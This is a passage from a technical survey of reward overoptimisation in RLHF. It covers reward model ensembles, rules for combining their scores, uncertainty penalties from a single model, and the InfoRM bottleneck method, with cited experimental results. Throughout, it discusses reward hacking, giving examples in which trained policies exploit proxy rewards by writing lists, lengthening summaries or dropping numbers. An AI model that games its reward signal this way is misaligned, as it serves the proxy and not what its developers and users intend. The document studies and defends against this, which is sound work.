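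Xu and colleagues nevertheless claim that a policy can optimise the pessimistic reward with no KL penalty. In tests on summaries of Reddit posts, PET raised the best-of-N win rate against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. Rescaling the reward cannot affect best-of-N, so this gain must come from better ranking, though the selected summaries still lost more often than they won. PPO without a KL penalty then produced a policy that moved far from the data but generally performed as well as or better than DPO and χPO. On film reviews, where the true reward was known, they report that their policy earned significantly more of it than the alternatives. This is stronger evidence that the gain survives optimisation, because it does not depend on a judge that the policy might also have learned to exploit.

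## Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained for the same task, whose scores developers combine into one. If the models give similar scores to responses like those in the preference data but different scores to other responses, developers can treat the difference as a sign that the data do not determine the score. Whether this sign is reliable depends on what caused the models to differ.

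### Where members differ

Suppose all members use the same fixed features and train on the same comparisons, but start from different random reward heads. Gradient descent moves every member towards the same fitted weight $\hat w_j$, so each step multiplies the gap between two members by $1-\eta\lambda_j/4$, the rate given earlier. In the two-direction example, with $\eta = 1$, less than a thousandth of the gap remains along the strong direction after 25 steps, while 37% remains along the weak direction after 10,000 steps. Along an undetermined direction, training never reduces the gap.

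The ensemble members agree in directions where the comparisons determine the weight, and can differ in others. How much they still differ along the weak direction depends on the size of the initial weights and the length of training. With enough training, every member reaches the fitted weight of 1, although the true weight is 0, so comparing them does not reveal the error.

Resampling the data produces a more meaningful gap between members. In a bootstrap, each member trains on its own random version of the dataset, such as one that counts each comparison either twice or not at all. The members' weights scatter around $\hat w_j$ with a variance of about $4/(n\lambda_j)$, the same as the variance of $\hat w_j$ around the true weight. Resampling adds no variance along an undetermined direction, because no version of the dataset contains differences along it.

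Neither method changes the pretrained features that the members start from. Pretraining several language models from scratch with different random seeds can give the members different features, so one may represent a distinction that another misses. But if all the models represent formality, for example, and the labels happen to favour formal responses by chance, they will all learn the same false weight on formality.

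| Source of diversity | Undetermined direction | Weakly determined direction | Distinction missing from one model's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward head | Members keep their initial gap | Gap shrinks as training goes on | Not reached |
| Resampled comparisons | No effect | Gap matches the sampling error | Not reached |
| Pretraining seed | Members can differ | Members share chance errors in the labels | Another member may have it |

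### Combining the scores

Coste and colleagues compared three ways of turning the scores $r_1, \dots, r_K$ into one. With $\bar r$ for their mean and $s^2$ for their variance, these are

$$\bar r, \qquad \min_i r_i, \qquad \bar r - c\,s^2.$$

A single member with a large enough overestimate can raise the ensemble's mean score, so the mean is not a conservative rule. If the members are linear heads on the same features, averaging their scores is the same as averaging their weights, so the ensemble reduces to a single linear head. Averaging five random initial weights makes their typical size 55% smaller, which helps along directions that the preference data does not determine. Averaging weights fitted to bootstrap resamples mostly recovers the weight fitted to the original data.

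Taking the minimum reward across members protects against an overestimate as long as at least one member does not share it, and there is no coefficient to tune. The variance rule subtracts a larger penalty where the members disagree more, and the developer scales this penalty with $c$.

Comparisons leave the prompt-only term of the reward undetermined, so members can differ arbitrarily in it, which can distort the minimum. If one member's scores for a prompt are all 10 points above the other members' scores, it will never supply the minimum there, and its ranking of the responses has no effect. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair. *BaseReward* tested this kind of penalty for another purpose. Prompt-only terms also distort the variance rule, but they do not change which response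 the mean ranks highest.

### Five members in the worked example

In the two-direction example, the weights of five bootstrapped members on the weak direction scatter around the fitted value of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, while the true weight is 0. If the policy moves 3 units along that direction, each member adds three times its weight to the score. The mean of the five scores then includes 3 points of false reward on average, the same as a single model. The smallest of five normal draws is on average 1.16 standard deviations below their centre, so taking the minimum score instead gives an average of $3 \times (1 - 1.16)$, or about −0.5 points.

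That average covers two kinds of outcome. In 58% of such ensembles, the members' weights differ in sign. The minimum then falls whichever way the policy moves along the weak direction, so the policy gains nothing by moving, as if the developer had truncated that direction. In the other 42%, all five weights are positive, and a 3-unit move still earns 1.3 points on average. All the weights are positive in 18% of ensembles with ten members and 3% of those with twenty.

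Under the variance rule, the false reward is about $t - ct^2$ after the policy has moved $t$ units, so the rule allows small moves and penalises large ones. With $c = 0.5$, the false reward peaks at 0.5 points after 1 unit and falls to −1.5 by 3 units. With $c = 0.1$, it is still 2.1 points at 3 units and keeps rising until 5 units.

The minimum lowers the weight along the strong direction, where the standard error is 0.02, only from 1 to about 0.98. It can be too cautious along the weak direction. If the true weight there were 1, the same move would be worth 3 points, but the minimum would on average score it as a slight loss.

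The members' weights also scatter around the fitted weight rather than the true one. If chance had put the fitted weight two standard errors too high, at 2, the minimum over the members would still give 2.5 points of false reward. Optimisation is most likely to push the policy along directions where the fitted weight is too high.

### Too few members for many directions

In the earlier case of 100 weak directions, a policy could gain about 30 points of false reward by moving 3 units. Five bootstrapped heads on the same features do nothing to prevent this, because the differences between their weight vectors span at most four directions. Along every direction perpendicular to those four, the heads give identical scores.

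A policy that moves 3 units within the remaining 96 dimensions can therefore gain about 32 points of false reward. All five members agree exactly on this gain, so the mean, the minimum and the variance rule all give the same result. The figure is slightly above 30 because the average of five bootstrapped heads still contains some resampling noise.

This is a worst case, because a real policy cannot move freely through feature space and members with separately trained features can disagree in more ways. But reward models have thousands of features, and five members sample the uncertainty in very few directions. Methods that use a single reward model avoid this limit by calculating the variance for every direction from the comparison covariance.

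### How well disagreement predicts error

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether ensemble members disagree most where they are wrong. All members started from the same pretrained language model, but each had its own random final layer and bootstrapped data, and training updated the whole network. The models were small (117 million to 1.3 billion parameters) and learned from the comparisons of Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues released.

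They first used disagreement to decide which comparisons to label. The 417-million-parameter ensemble selected one pair from each random batch of 16, up to a total of 4,096 pairs. Selecting the pairs with the most disagreement did not significantly improve accuracy over random selection, and neither did two other selection rules. D-optimal selection, which also accounts for how much the chosen pairs overlap, did succeed in the experiments of Shen and colleagues.

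To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained an oracle on all the human labels and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They trained ensembles on labels drawn from those probabilities, then compared each ensemble's disagreement on each pair with its error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42, so even in the larger ensemble, disagreement explained only about 13% of the variance. Bootstrapping made no significant difference.

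A low correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error does not prove that disagreement is a poor estimate of uncertainty. An estimate of uncertainty gives the likely size of an error, but the actual error varies by chance, so even a perfect estimate would predict it only loosely. The test pairs also came from an existing dataset rather than from a policy optimised against the ensemble, where errors should differ more in size and be easier to tell apart.

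Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble estimates uncertainty poorly because its members all start from the same pretrained model. Starting from good features reduces the number of comparisons needed, but it also keeps the members similar. Gleave and Irving suggest pretraining several smaller models instead, and speculate from the trend in their results that thousands of members might give adequate estimates.

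### Cautious rules under optimisation

Coste and colleagues tested whether ensembles reduce overoptimisation, using the design of Gao and colleagues with open models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the main proxy reward models 44 million, and the gold reward model 7 billion. Each ensemble had five members, which differed only in the initial reward head and the order of the training data. Every member trained on all the comparisons, because withholding some of them lowered accuracy. Coste and colleagues ran the main comparisons both with clean labels and with a random 25% of the labels flipped, and ran most follow-up tests with flipped labels only.

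Under best-of-N with up to 12,500 samples, all three rules beat the average single reward model. The final gold reward was up to about 30% higher with clean labels and 75% higher with noisy ones (70% in the abstract). Since the zero of the reward scale is arbitrary, the shape of the curves is more informative than these percentages. With noisy labels, the gold reward eventually fell under the mean but not under the minimum or the variance rule.

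PPO was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance rule reduced overoptimisation but did not remove it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 removed it with no notable loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to achieve the same, which kept its gold reward well below what the ensembles reached.

Disagreement among the members during PPO was consistent with policies exploiting individual members. With noisy labels, the variance among the members grew by a factor of about 2.5 when the policy optimised the mean, but by only about 20% under the variance rule with $c = 0.1$. Ensembles of four members did noticeably better than ensembles of three, and adding a fifth member helped little. The cautious rules kept their advantage with proxies of 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as large as the policy.

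The design favoured ensembles in two ways. The compared responses came from the policy's starting model, so the data covered the region where optimisation began. The label errors were random flips, which members can fit differently, whereas a bias shared by the labellers would have affected every member.

### Pretraining seeds against fine-tuning seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and varied the pretraining as well. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes. Copies of the same size differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each copy, giving 25 per size. They grouped these into ensembles of five whose members came from either the same pretrained copy or different ones.

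The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed more under best-of-64 selection. The selected summaries scored 2.21 points above an average sample under the reward model that chose them, 1.96 points under models with the same pretraining, and 1.68 points under models with different pretraining. Comparing members with the same pretraining therefore reveals less than half as much of the overestimate as comparing members with different pretraining. Two models with the same pretraining chose the same summary from the 64 samples 43% of the time, compared with 26% for two with different pretraining.

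The ensembles were evaluated with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same human data. The table gives the share of prompts on which this model scored the selected response above one from the starting policy. Responses were selected by best-of-64 for summaries and best-of-32 for dialogue.

| Task and reward model size | Single model | Mean, fine-tuning seeds | Mean, pretraining seeds | Minimum, pretraining seeds |
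|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% | 72.7% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% | 84.1% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% | 74.1% |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% | 77.6% |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% | 79.2% |

Varying the pretraining seed helped more than varying the fine-tuning seed in every row. The choice of rule for combining the models' scores mattered less, and the mean usually did best. These results are compatible with those of Coste and colleagues, who searched up to 12,500 samples with much smaller reward models. The minimum beat the mean only for summaries with the smallest reward models, so taking the minimum may help mainly when the reward models are weak or the search is extensive.

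In reinforcement learning, neither kind of ensemble always prevented a lower KL penalty from reducing the evaluator's score for the policy. When Eisenstein and colleagues halved the penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 with the smallest reward models on the dialogue task, the score fell from 1.03 to −0.35 with a single reward model and from 1.50 to 0.04 with the mean over fine-tuning seeds. It fell much less, from 1.75 to 1.22, with the mean over pretraining seeds. With the 3-billion-parameter reward models, the same change raised the score in all three cases.

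The evaluator was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles, so it may have shared some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the test of the largest reward models using PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on those comparisons, as the evaluator. PaLM 2 also preferred the responses obtained with ensembles, but its judgements showed more reward hacking under reinforcement learning than the T5 evaluator's had.

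### Failures that every member shares

Some reward hacks persisted even when the reward models in the ensemble had different pretraining. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After reinforcement learning with the ensemble, or with any of three of the five individual reward models, about half of the responses were lists. On the summary task, the ensemble's policy doubled the length of both its summaries and the passages it copied from the original post. On a third task, in which the reward measured whether a news summary was consistent with its source, all the policies learned to write short summaries that left out numbers.

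Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Their plots of these failures show only the mean. Taking the minimum instead might have limited the lists, since two of the five reward models led to them less often, but it cannot correct an error that every member makes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that such an error cannot be detected from the members' scores alone.

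### Cheaper ensembles

Running five full reward models takes about five times the memory and computation of one, and pretraining five language models takes far more computation. Most designs that use fewer resources share a pretrained network and duplicate only a small part of it.

One option is to give each member a low-rank adapter. The pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ stays fixed, and member $i$ adds its own small correction, $B_iA_i$, the product of two thin matrices. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, trained five adapters on a 7-billion-parameter model while adjusting only 1.25% as many parameters as the model contains. Ordinary adapters gave poor estimates of uncertainty. Zhai and colleagues suspected that the adapters were too alike, so they added a term to training that pushes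 the matrices $A_i$ apart. It stacks them into one matrix $A$ and increases

$$\frac{\lVert A\rVert_*}{\lVert A\rVert_F} = \frac{\sum_k \sigma_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}},$$

where the $\sigma_k$ are the singular values of $A$. This ratio is 1 if all the adapters read a single direction of the hidden state, and it is largest when they read many directions equally.

The term makes the adapters differ everywhere, including where comparisons are not sparse. The rest of the loss makes this worse because it fits the members' average score to the comparisons instead of fitting each member separately. If the members were linear heads on shared features, they would all receive the same gradient. The initial gaps between them would then never close, even along strong directions, so their disagreement would contain no information about the data. Adapters are more complicated than linear heads, so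 this is a concern but not a proven fault.

On Reddit summaries, with a 1.3-billion-parameter policy and a larger gold reward model, optimising the mean of the diverse ensemble still led to clear overoptimisation. In an experiment with four random seeds, subtracting a multiple of the members' standard deviation removed the overoptimisation, lowering the proxy reward and raising the gold reward. Zhai and colleagues also report higher gold rewards than standard RLHF on summaries and dialogue, but their baseline used a single, fully trained reward model and a different form of KL penalty, so several changes could explain the gap. They acknowledge that penalising disagreement may also discourage good but unusual responses.

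A design that needs still less compute shares the whole encoder (every layer below the reward head) and gives each member only its own head. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) compared three heads on one encoder with three separate reward models, using the minimum of the three rewards in both cases. The proxy reward models had 1.3 billion parameters and the gold model had 6.7 billion. Under PPO, averaged over three seeds, gold reward rose and then fell with a single reward model, while both ensembles avoided most of the decline and reached similar gold rewards. The shared-encoder ensemble needed one pass over the data, compared with three for the separate models.

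The similarity may be due as much to the limits of the full ensemble, whose members also started from the same pretrained model, as to the strength of the multi-head one. Three heads on the same features can disagree along at most two independent directions. Ahmed and colleagues justify using three by saying that earlier work found no gain from a fourth or fifth member, but Coste and colleagues found a noticeable gain from the fourth. *UMM-RM* (2025), which expands one reward model into a mixture of expert sub-networks and then merges them, cites a comparison in which adapters reduced reward hacking more than separate linear heads did.

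Weight averaging, used in a method called WARM, reduces computation the most. Developers train several reward models under different conditions, average their parameters and keep a single network. *UMM-RM* describes the aim as more reliable scores outside the training distribution. For linear heads on shared features, weight averaging gives the same scores as the mean rule, so it would give the full 3 points of false reward in the worked example. For whole networks, the two are only approximately equal, and averaging makes sense only if the members started from the same pretrained model, because otherwise their parameters do not correspond. The method therefore cannot use the pretraining diversity that helped most in the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues. Hahami and colleagues note that it also leaves no spread of scores from which to calculate a penalty.

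*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, found that model size and initialisation had the largest effect on performance, so they may matter more than the choice among these designs.

### One formula behind the three rules

Hahami and colleagues showed that the mean, the minimum and the variance rule are all special cases or approximations of one expression. They treat the reward of a response as uncertain, with a probability distribution $p$ that an ensemble might supply. An imagined adversary may replace $p$ with a worse distribution $Q$, but pays for the change in proportion to its KL divergence. The cautious reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

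$$\tilde r = \min_Q \Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\}.$$

To solve this, define a distribution that shifts probability towards low rewards:

$$Q^*(r) = \frac{p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

Writing out the divergence between $Q$ and $Q^*$ gives

$$\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,Q^*) = \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p) + \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\log Z.$$

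The adversary's total is therefore $\beta D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,Q^*) - \beta\log Z$. Only the first term depends on $Q$, and it is zero when $Q = Q^*$, so

$$\tilde r = -\beta\,\log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

If $p$ gives equal weight to each of $K$ members, the expectation is the average of $e^{-r_i/\beta}$. For very large $\beta$, the penalty for changing the distribution keeps it close to $p$, and $\tilde r$ approaches the mean. For very small $\beta$, the member with the lowest score dominates the average, and $\tilde r$ approaches the minimum. $\tilde r$ is always at least the minimum and at most $\beta\log K$ above it.

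The variance rule follows if $p$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The expectation is then $\exp(-\mu/\beta + \sigma^2/2\beta^2)$, which gives

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

For other distributions, the variance rule leaves out further terms, starting with one that depends on skewness. Hahami and colleagues also suggest using the KL penalty of the policy's own objective as $\beta$. This fixes the variance coefficient at $1/(2\beta)$, so the developer no longer has to tune it. They do this for simplicity and say the two quantities need not be equal.

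They warn that the variance rule can give a score below that of every member. Suppose the five members' weights on the weak direction are −0.16, 0.50, 1.00, 1.50 and 2.16, which are typical values for five draws. After a 3-unit move along that direction, the mean score is 3 and the lowest is −0.49.

| $\beta$ | Exact formula | Variance rule with coefficient $1/(2\beta)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.71 | 2.64 |
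| 1 | 0.96 | −0.59 |
| 0.2 | −0.17 | −15.0 |

The two agree when $\beta$ is large. At $\beta = 1$, the variance rule gives a score below the lowest member's, and at $\beta = 0.2$ its score is far below. A normal distribution does allow scores lower than any of five samples, but with a standard deviation of 3 and $\beta = 0.2$, the adversary's distribution $Q^*$ would be centred 15 standard deviations below the mean, where the normal curve is not a useful description of real reward models.

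The variance is also hard to estimate from a small ensemble. For normally distributed scores, the relative standard error of a variance estimated from $K$ members is $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$, which is about 71% for five members and falls to 10% only at 201. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles, because the exact formula overestimates the reward on average when applied to a few samples, and skewness and the later terms are even harder to estimate than the variance. This advice is hard to follow at the small values of $\beta$ where the variance rule breaks down, and they did not test it experimentally.

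Experiments by Coste and colleagues suggest that the two values of $\beta$ should differ. The experiments used PPO with a KL penalty of 0.01 and a variance coefficient of 0.1. If the KL penalty also set the variance coefficient, the coefficient would be $1/(2\beta) = 50$, which is 500 times as large. A coefficient of 0.1 corresponds to an adversary with $\beta = 5$. If the members' scores differ by only about a point, the formula gives nearly their mean at this value.

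The derivation also does not establish that caution is right. If one trusts $p$ and wants the highest expected reward, the correct score is simply the mean, because the policy's objective is linear in the reward. Hahami and colleagues derive a second formula, from a Bayesian argument without an adversary, in which the signs are reversed and uncertainty raises the reward:

$$\beta\,\log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{r/\beta}\big].$$

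The argument for subtracting a penalty therefore depends on distrusting $p$. Distrust is reasonable when the ensemble has only five members, all from one pretrained model, but this also makes the size of the penalty unreliable.

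## Uncertainty penalties from a single reward model

An ensemble estimates uncertainty from the spread of scores across a few reward models, but the comparison covariance of a single reward model gives the uncertainty in every direction of its feature space. A developer can use this covariance to calculate how far wrong a score is likely to be, then subtract a multiple of that amount from the score.

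### The confidence ellipsoid

The error bound that Zhu and colleagues proved for the reward head also defines a region of plausible reward heads. With high probability, the true head $w$ satisfies

$$(w-\hat w)^{\top}(\Sigma + cI)(w-\hat w) \le R^2,$$

where $c$ is a small constant that keeps the matrix invertible and, if $c$ is small enough, $R$ shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$. This region is an ellipsoid centred on the fitted head $\hat w$. It is narrow along directions with large eigenvalues and long along weakly determined ones.

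Pessimistic maximum likelihood scores a policy with the least favourable head in the ellipsoid. Let $v$ be the policy's average feature vector minus a fixed reference vector. The lowest score is then

$$\min_{w}\, v^{\top}w = v^{\top}\hat w - R\sqrt{v^{\top}(\Sigma+cI)^{-1}v}.$$

The square root is large when the policy has moved a long way along directions in which compared responses rarely differed.

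Zhu and colleagues' guarantee for this method has a short proof. If the true head lies in the ellipsoid, no policy's pessimistic score exceeds its true reward. The method picks the policy with the highest pessimistic score, so that policy's true reward is at least the best policy's pessimistic score. The chosen policy's true reward is therefore below the best policy's by at most twice the best policy's penalty. This means the comparisons need to cover the best policy well, but not the bad policies that an optimiser might otherwise find.

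### Four responses and one unlucky label

Zhu and colleagues also constructed a case, with one prompt and four responses, in which ordinary maximum likelihood fails no matter how many comparisons there are. This description omits a third feature, which is zero for all four responses.

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| B | (1, 0) | −1.0 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 |
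| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

All but one of the $n$ comparisons are between A and B, and the last is between B and C. B is worse than C but has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. When B wins, maximum likelihood makes the weight on the first feature positive, which puts A above D and B above C. A policy that picks the top response then loses at least 1 point. The expected loss is therefore at least 0.27 for every $n$, more than the 0.1 that Zhu and colleagues state.

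The penalty prevents this. If B wins, the fitted first weight is about 1.36 with 10,000 comparisons and their limit of 2 on the length of the weight vector. The eigenvalue along the first feature is $1/n$, so the usual formula gives the weight a standard error of 2. With C as the reference and a penalty of one standard error, B scores $1.36 - 2 = -0.64$ and A scores −0.54. D scores about $0.10 - 0.02 = 0.08$, so the policy correctly picks D.

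This result depends on the reference vector. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data, but this is safe only if the response it belongs to is also good. Here the most common vector is B's. Response D differs from B along the uncertain feature, so it incurs a penalty of 2. Even if C wins its comparison, D scores only $1.56 - 2 = -0.44$, while A scores 0.08. The pessimistic policy now picks A every time and does worse than maximum likelihood, which fails only 27% of the time. The theorem still holds, but the best policy's penalty is now so large that the bound is vacuous.

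### How large the penalty should be

With $p(1-p)$ taken as 1/4, the standard error of the score for a displacement $v$ is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{4}{n}\,v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v}.$$

In the two-direction example, the standard error is 3 points for a 3-unit move along the weak direction and 0.06 points for the same move along the strong one. Subtracting one standard error reduces the false reward from 3 points to 0 and the true reward from 3 points to 2.94.

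Spectral truncation also reduces the reward for the weak move to 0, but it treats movement either way along the weak direction as neutral, whereas the penalty discourages both. If the weak trait is a dangerous recommendation with a true weight of −1, the fitted weight has the wrong sign 16% of the time, as before, and the reward model then rewards the recommendation. With the penalty, it does so only if the fitted weight exceeds 1, which has a probability of about 2%.

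A penalty of one standard error is too small when a policy can choose among many weak directions. In the earlier case of 100 weak directions, a 3-unit move along the fitted weights gained about 30 points of false reward. The standard error of that move is 3 points, so about 27 points remain after the penalty. In 101 dimensions, an ellipsoid that contains the true head 95% of the time has a radius of 11.2 standard errors. A penalty of that size would remove all of the false reward and reduce the reward for the strong move by 0.67 points.

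With 4,096 features, the same calculation gives a radius of about 65 standard errors. The penalty on the strong move would then be 3.9 points, more than the 3 points the move is worth. A penalty large enough to provide the guarantee can therefore stop useful optimisation, so developers tune its size instead.

### Uncertainty from the last layer

Zhu and colleagues note that their algorithm may not be directly usable when the reward is a neural network. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, adapted the idea by treating a trained reward model's last hidden state as fixed. They defined the uncertainty of a score as

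$$U(x,y) = b\sqrt{\phi^{\top}M^{-1}\phi}, \qquad M = cI + \sum_{i}\big(\phi_{w,i}\phi_{w,i}^{\top} + \phi_{l,i}\phi_{l,i}^{\top}\big),$$

where $\phi_{w,i}$ and $\phi_{l,i}$ are the feature vectors of the chosen and rejected responses in comparison $i$. The matrix $M$ needs inverting only once, after which each new response takes about $d^2$ operations. For 4,096 features this is 17 million, a negligible cost beside running a network with 7 billion parameters. The derivation assumes an infinitely wide network and includes an additional constant, which they drop, so $U$ can compare responses but is not a calibrated error bar.

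They tested whether $U$ can warn of overoptimisation, using PPO with no KL penalty, 7-billion-parameter policies and proxy reward models, and 13-billion-parameter gold reward models. On both dialogue and summaries, $U$ rose as the gap between proxy and gold reward widened. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models did not rise steadily on summaries. A Gaussian process fitted to the same features, another way of estimating uncertainty, did about as well as $U$ on dialogue but rose too early on summaries, while the proxy and gold rewards still agreed. $U$ and the gap may be correlated partly because both grow during training. This correlation is enough to warn that a run has gone too far, but it does not show that $U$ can identify which responses the reward model overrates.

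Their training method, adversarial policy optimisation (AdvPO), does not subtract $U$ from each response's score. It finds one unfavourable reward head for the whole policy. If $g$ is the average feature vector of the policy's responses minus that of a set of reference responses, this head is

$$\hat w - b\,\frac{M^{-1}g}{\sqrt{g^{\top}M^{-1}g}},$$

and it changes as the policy moves. Zhang and colleagues proved that this is less conservative than penalising each response separately. For example, if half the policy's responses move 3 units one way along a weak direction and half move 3 units the other way, $g$ has no component there and AdvPO charges nothing. Separate penalties charge every response. AdvPO gives the right average in this case, because an error in a linear weight would cancel between the two halves.

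They trained reward models on human preferences and used GPT-4 to compare the resulting policies. People decided the cases where GPT-4's verdict was a tie or depended on the order of the responses. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each method won and lost.

| Comparison | Dialogue (200 prompts) | Summaries (100 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| $U$ subtracted per response, against PPO | 33.5–27.0 | 50–30 |
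| $U$ subtracted per response, against ensemble penalty | 39.5–31.0 | 64–26 |
| AdvPO against PPO | 31.0–20.0 | 75–18 |
| AdvPO against PPO with reference responses | 35.5–25.0 | 55–39 |
| AdvPO against $U$ subtracted per response | 36.0–24.5 | 67–30 |
| AdvPO against AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5–30.5 | 74–17 |

AdvPO won every comparison, but its margin over PPO with the same reference responses is less than two standard errors on both tasks. The choice of checkpoint also favoured AdvPO. Zhang and colleagues kept the PPO checkpoint with the highest reward on validation prompts, but overoptimisation inflates that reward. For AdvPO, they also required that uncertainty had not kept rising, so some of the advantage may come from a better stopping rule.

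### Uncertainty in the layers below

The reward head is a small part of what training changes. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, estimated uncertainty in the parameters of low-rank adapters. They used the Laplace approximation, which treats the plausible parameter values as normally distributed around the fitted ones, with a covariance equal to the inverse of the loss curvature. The variance of a score is then

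$$\Lambda(x,y) = \nabla r^{\top}\,(nH + cI)^{-1}\,\nabla r,$$

where $\nabla r$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the adapter parameters, $H$ is the average curvature per comparison, and $c$ comes from a prior centred on zero. For a linear reward head, the gradient is the feature vector, and $\Lambda$ is the squared standard error with a ridge term added. The method needs no retraining, but scoring a response requires its gradient as well as a forward pass.

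Yang and colleagues tested the Laplace penalty with a 70-million-parameter proxy, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and up to 12,500 samples for each of 1,000 prompts. With the ordinary reward model, the gold reward began to fall at large $N$. Subtracting a multiple of either $\Lambda$ or its square root mitigated this, and $\Lambda$ perhaps worked slightly better at lower KL divergence. An ensemble also did much better than the single model, and adding the Laplace penalty to the ensemble improved it further. Yang and colleagues state in their conclusion that the method also works in RLHF, but their results section covers only best-of-N.

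The slight difference may arise because the square-root penalty shrinks the gap between responses when they all share a large variance. The prompt-only reward term adds a shared variance, which is set by the prior alone. Suppose this variance is 100, and a weak direction adds 9 to the variance of one response. The square-root penalty is then 10 for an ordinary response and 10.4 for the uncertain one. The difference is 0.4, but it would be 3 without the prompt-only term. Penalising $\Lambda$ itself preserves the difference of 9. Subtracting a reference response's gradient, as Zhu and colleagues do with features, would remove the problem.

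Their ensemble formula assumes that the members' errors are independent, so it gives five members a standard error $\sqrt5$ times smaller than one member's. But members trained on the same comparisons share the errors in those labels. In the two-direction example, the formula would subtract 1.3 points instead of 3, even if all five members had the same false weight.

### Learned reward distributions

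A network can also learn to output a variance $s^2(x,y)$ beside each average reward $\mu(x,y)$. If the rewards of two responses are independent and normally distributed, the probability that the first wins is approximately

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu_0-\mu_1}{\sqrt{1+\pi(s_0^2+s_1^2)/8}}\right).$$

The network can therefore fit an evenly split set of labels by predicting similar averages or a large variance. Labels for one pair are not enough to tell these apart, so the predicted variance depends on how the network generalises across pairs.

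A variance learned this way also need not fall as comparisons accumulate, since it should stay large if people disagree about a kind of response. Along an undetermined direction, the comparisons don't train the network to raise the variance, so it is extrapolated, as the average is. A response can then have a wrong score and a small variance. Priors on the weights, such as those in Duan and colleagues' Bayesian reward model, address uncertainty about parameters more directly.

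### An information bottleneck and a distance penalty

InfoRM, the method of Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, also learns distributions, but over the features. Its encoder turns a response into a normal distribution over a compressed feature vector $s$, and a small network computes the reward from a sample of $s$. Training maximises

$$\log\sigma\big(r(s_w)-r(s_l)\big) - \beta\sum_{y\in\{y_w,\,y_l\}} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(s\mid x,y)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big).$$

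The KL term penalises the information $s$ carries about the response. A dimension of $s$ that contains only standard normal noise adds nothing to this penalty, so the network can reduce it by discarding any trait that does little to predict the labels.

This works much like truncation. In the two-direction example, suppose both true weights are 1. Knowing the strong trait lowers the average loss per comparison by about 0.1, and knowing the weak one lowers it by about 0.00005. A rough calculation suggests that any $\beta$ between 0.0001 and 0.1 would keep the strong trait and drop the weak one. A rare but dangerous trait would disappear in the same way.

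Miao and colleagues then looked at where reward-hacked responses fall in the compressed space. GPT-4 labelled the hacked responses, and across four language models and 15 datasets these lay far from the responses of the policy's starting model, while normal responses from the trained policy stayed close. They measured this with the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D_M(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^{\top}S^{-1}(s-\mu)},$$

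where $\mu$ and $S$ are the mean and covariance of the starting model's responses. This counts distance in standard deviations, so a short move along a direction with little variation can count as a long one. During reinforcement learning, they subtract $\gamma D_M$ from each reward. The share of responses that are statistical outliers by this measure, at a threshold such as 1%, also serves as a warning that training should stop. They did not observe the outlier pattern in standard reward models, so a developer cannot count on the penalty working without the bottleneck.

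GPT-4 also judged the trained policies. On helpfulness prompts with Llama 2 7B, InfoRM without the distance penalty won 58.5% of comparisons against a standard reward model and lost 13.9%. Against an ensemble that took the minimum score, it won 44.0% and lost 17.7%. Adding the distance penalty made a smaller difference.

| Policy | Helpfulness, with penalty against without | Harmlessness, with penalty against without |
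|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 28.2–24.2 | 39.2–16.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 31.5–19.4 | 42.0–20.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.5–28.1 | 34.8–19.6 |

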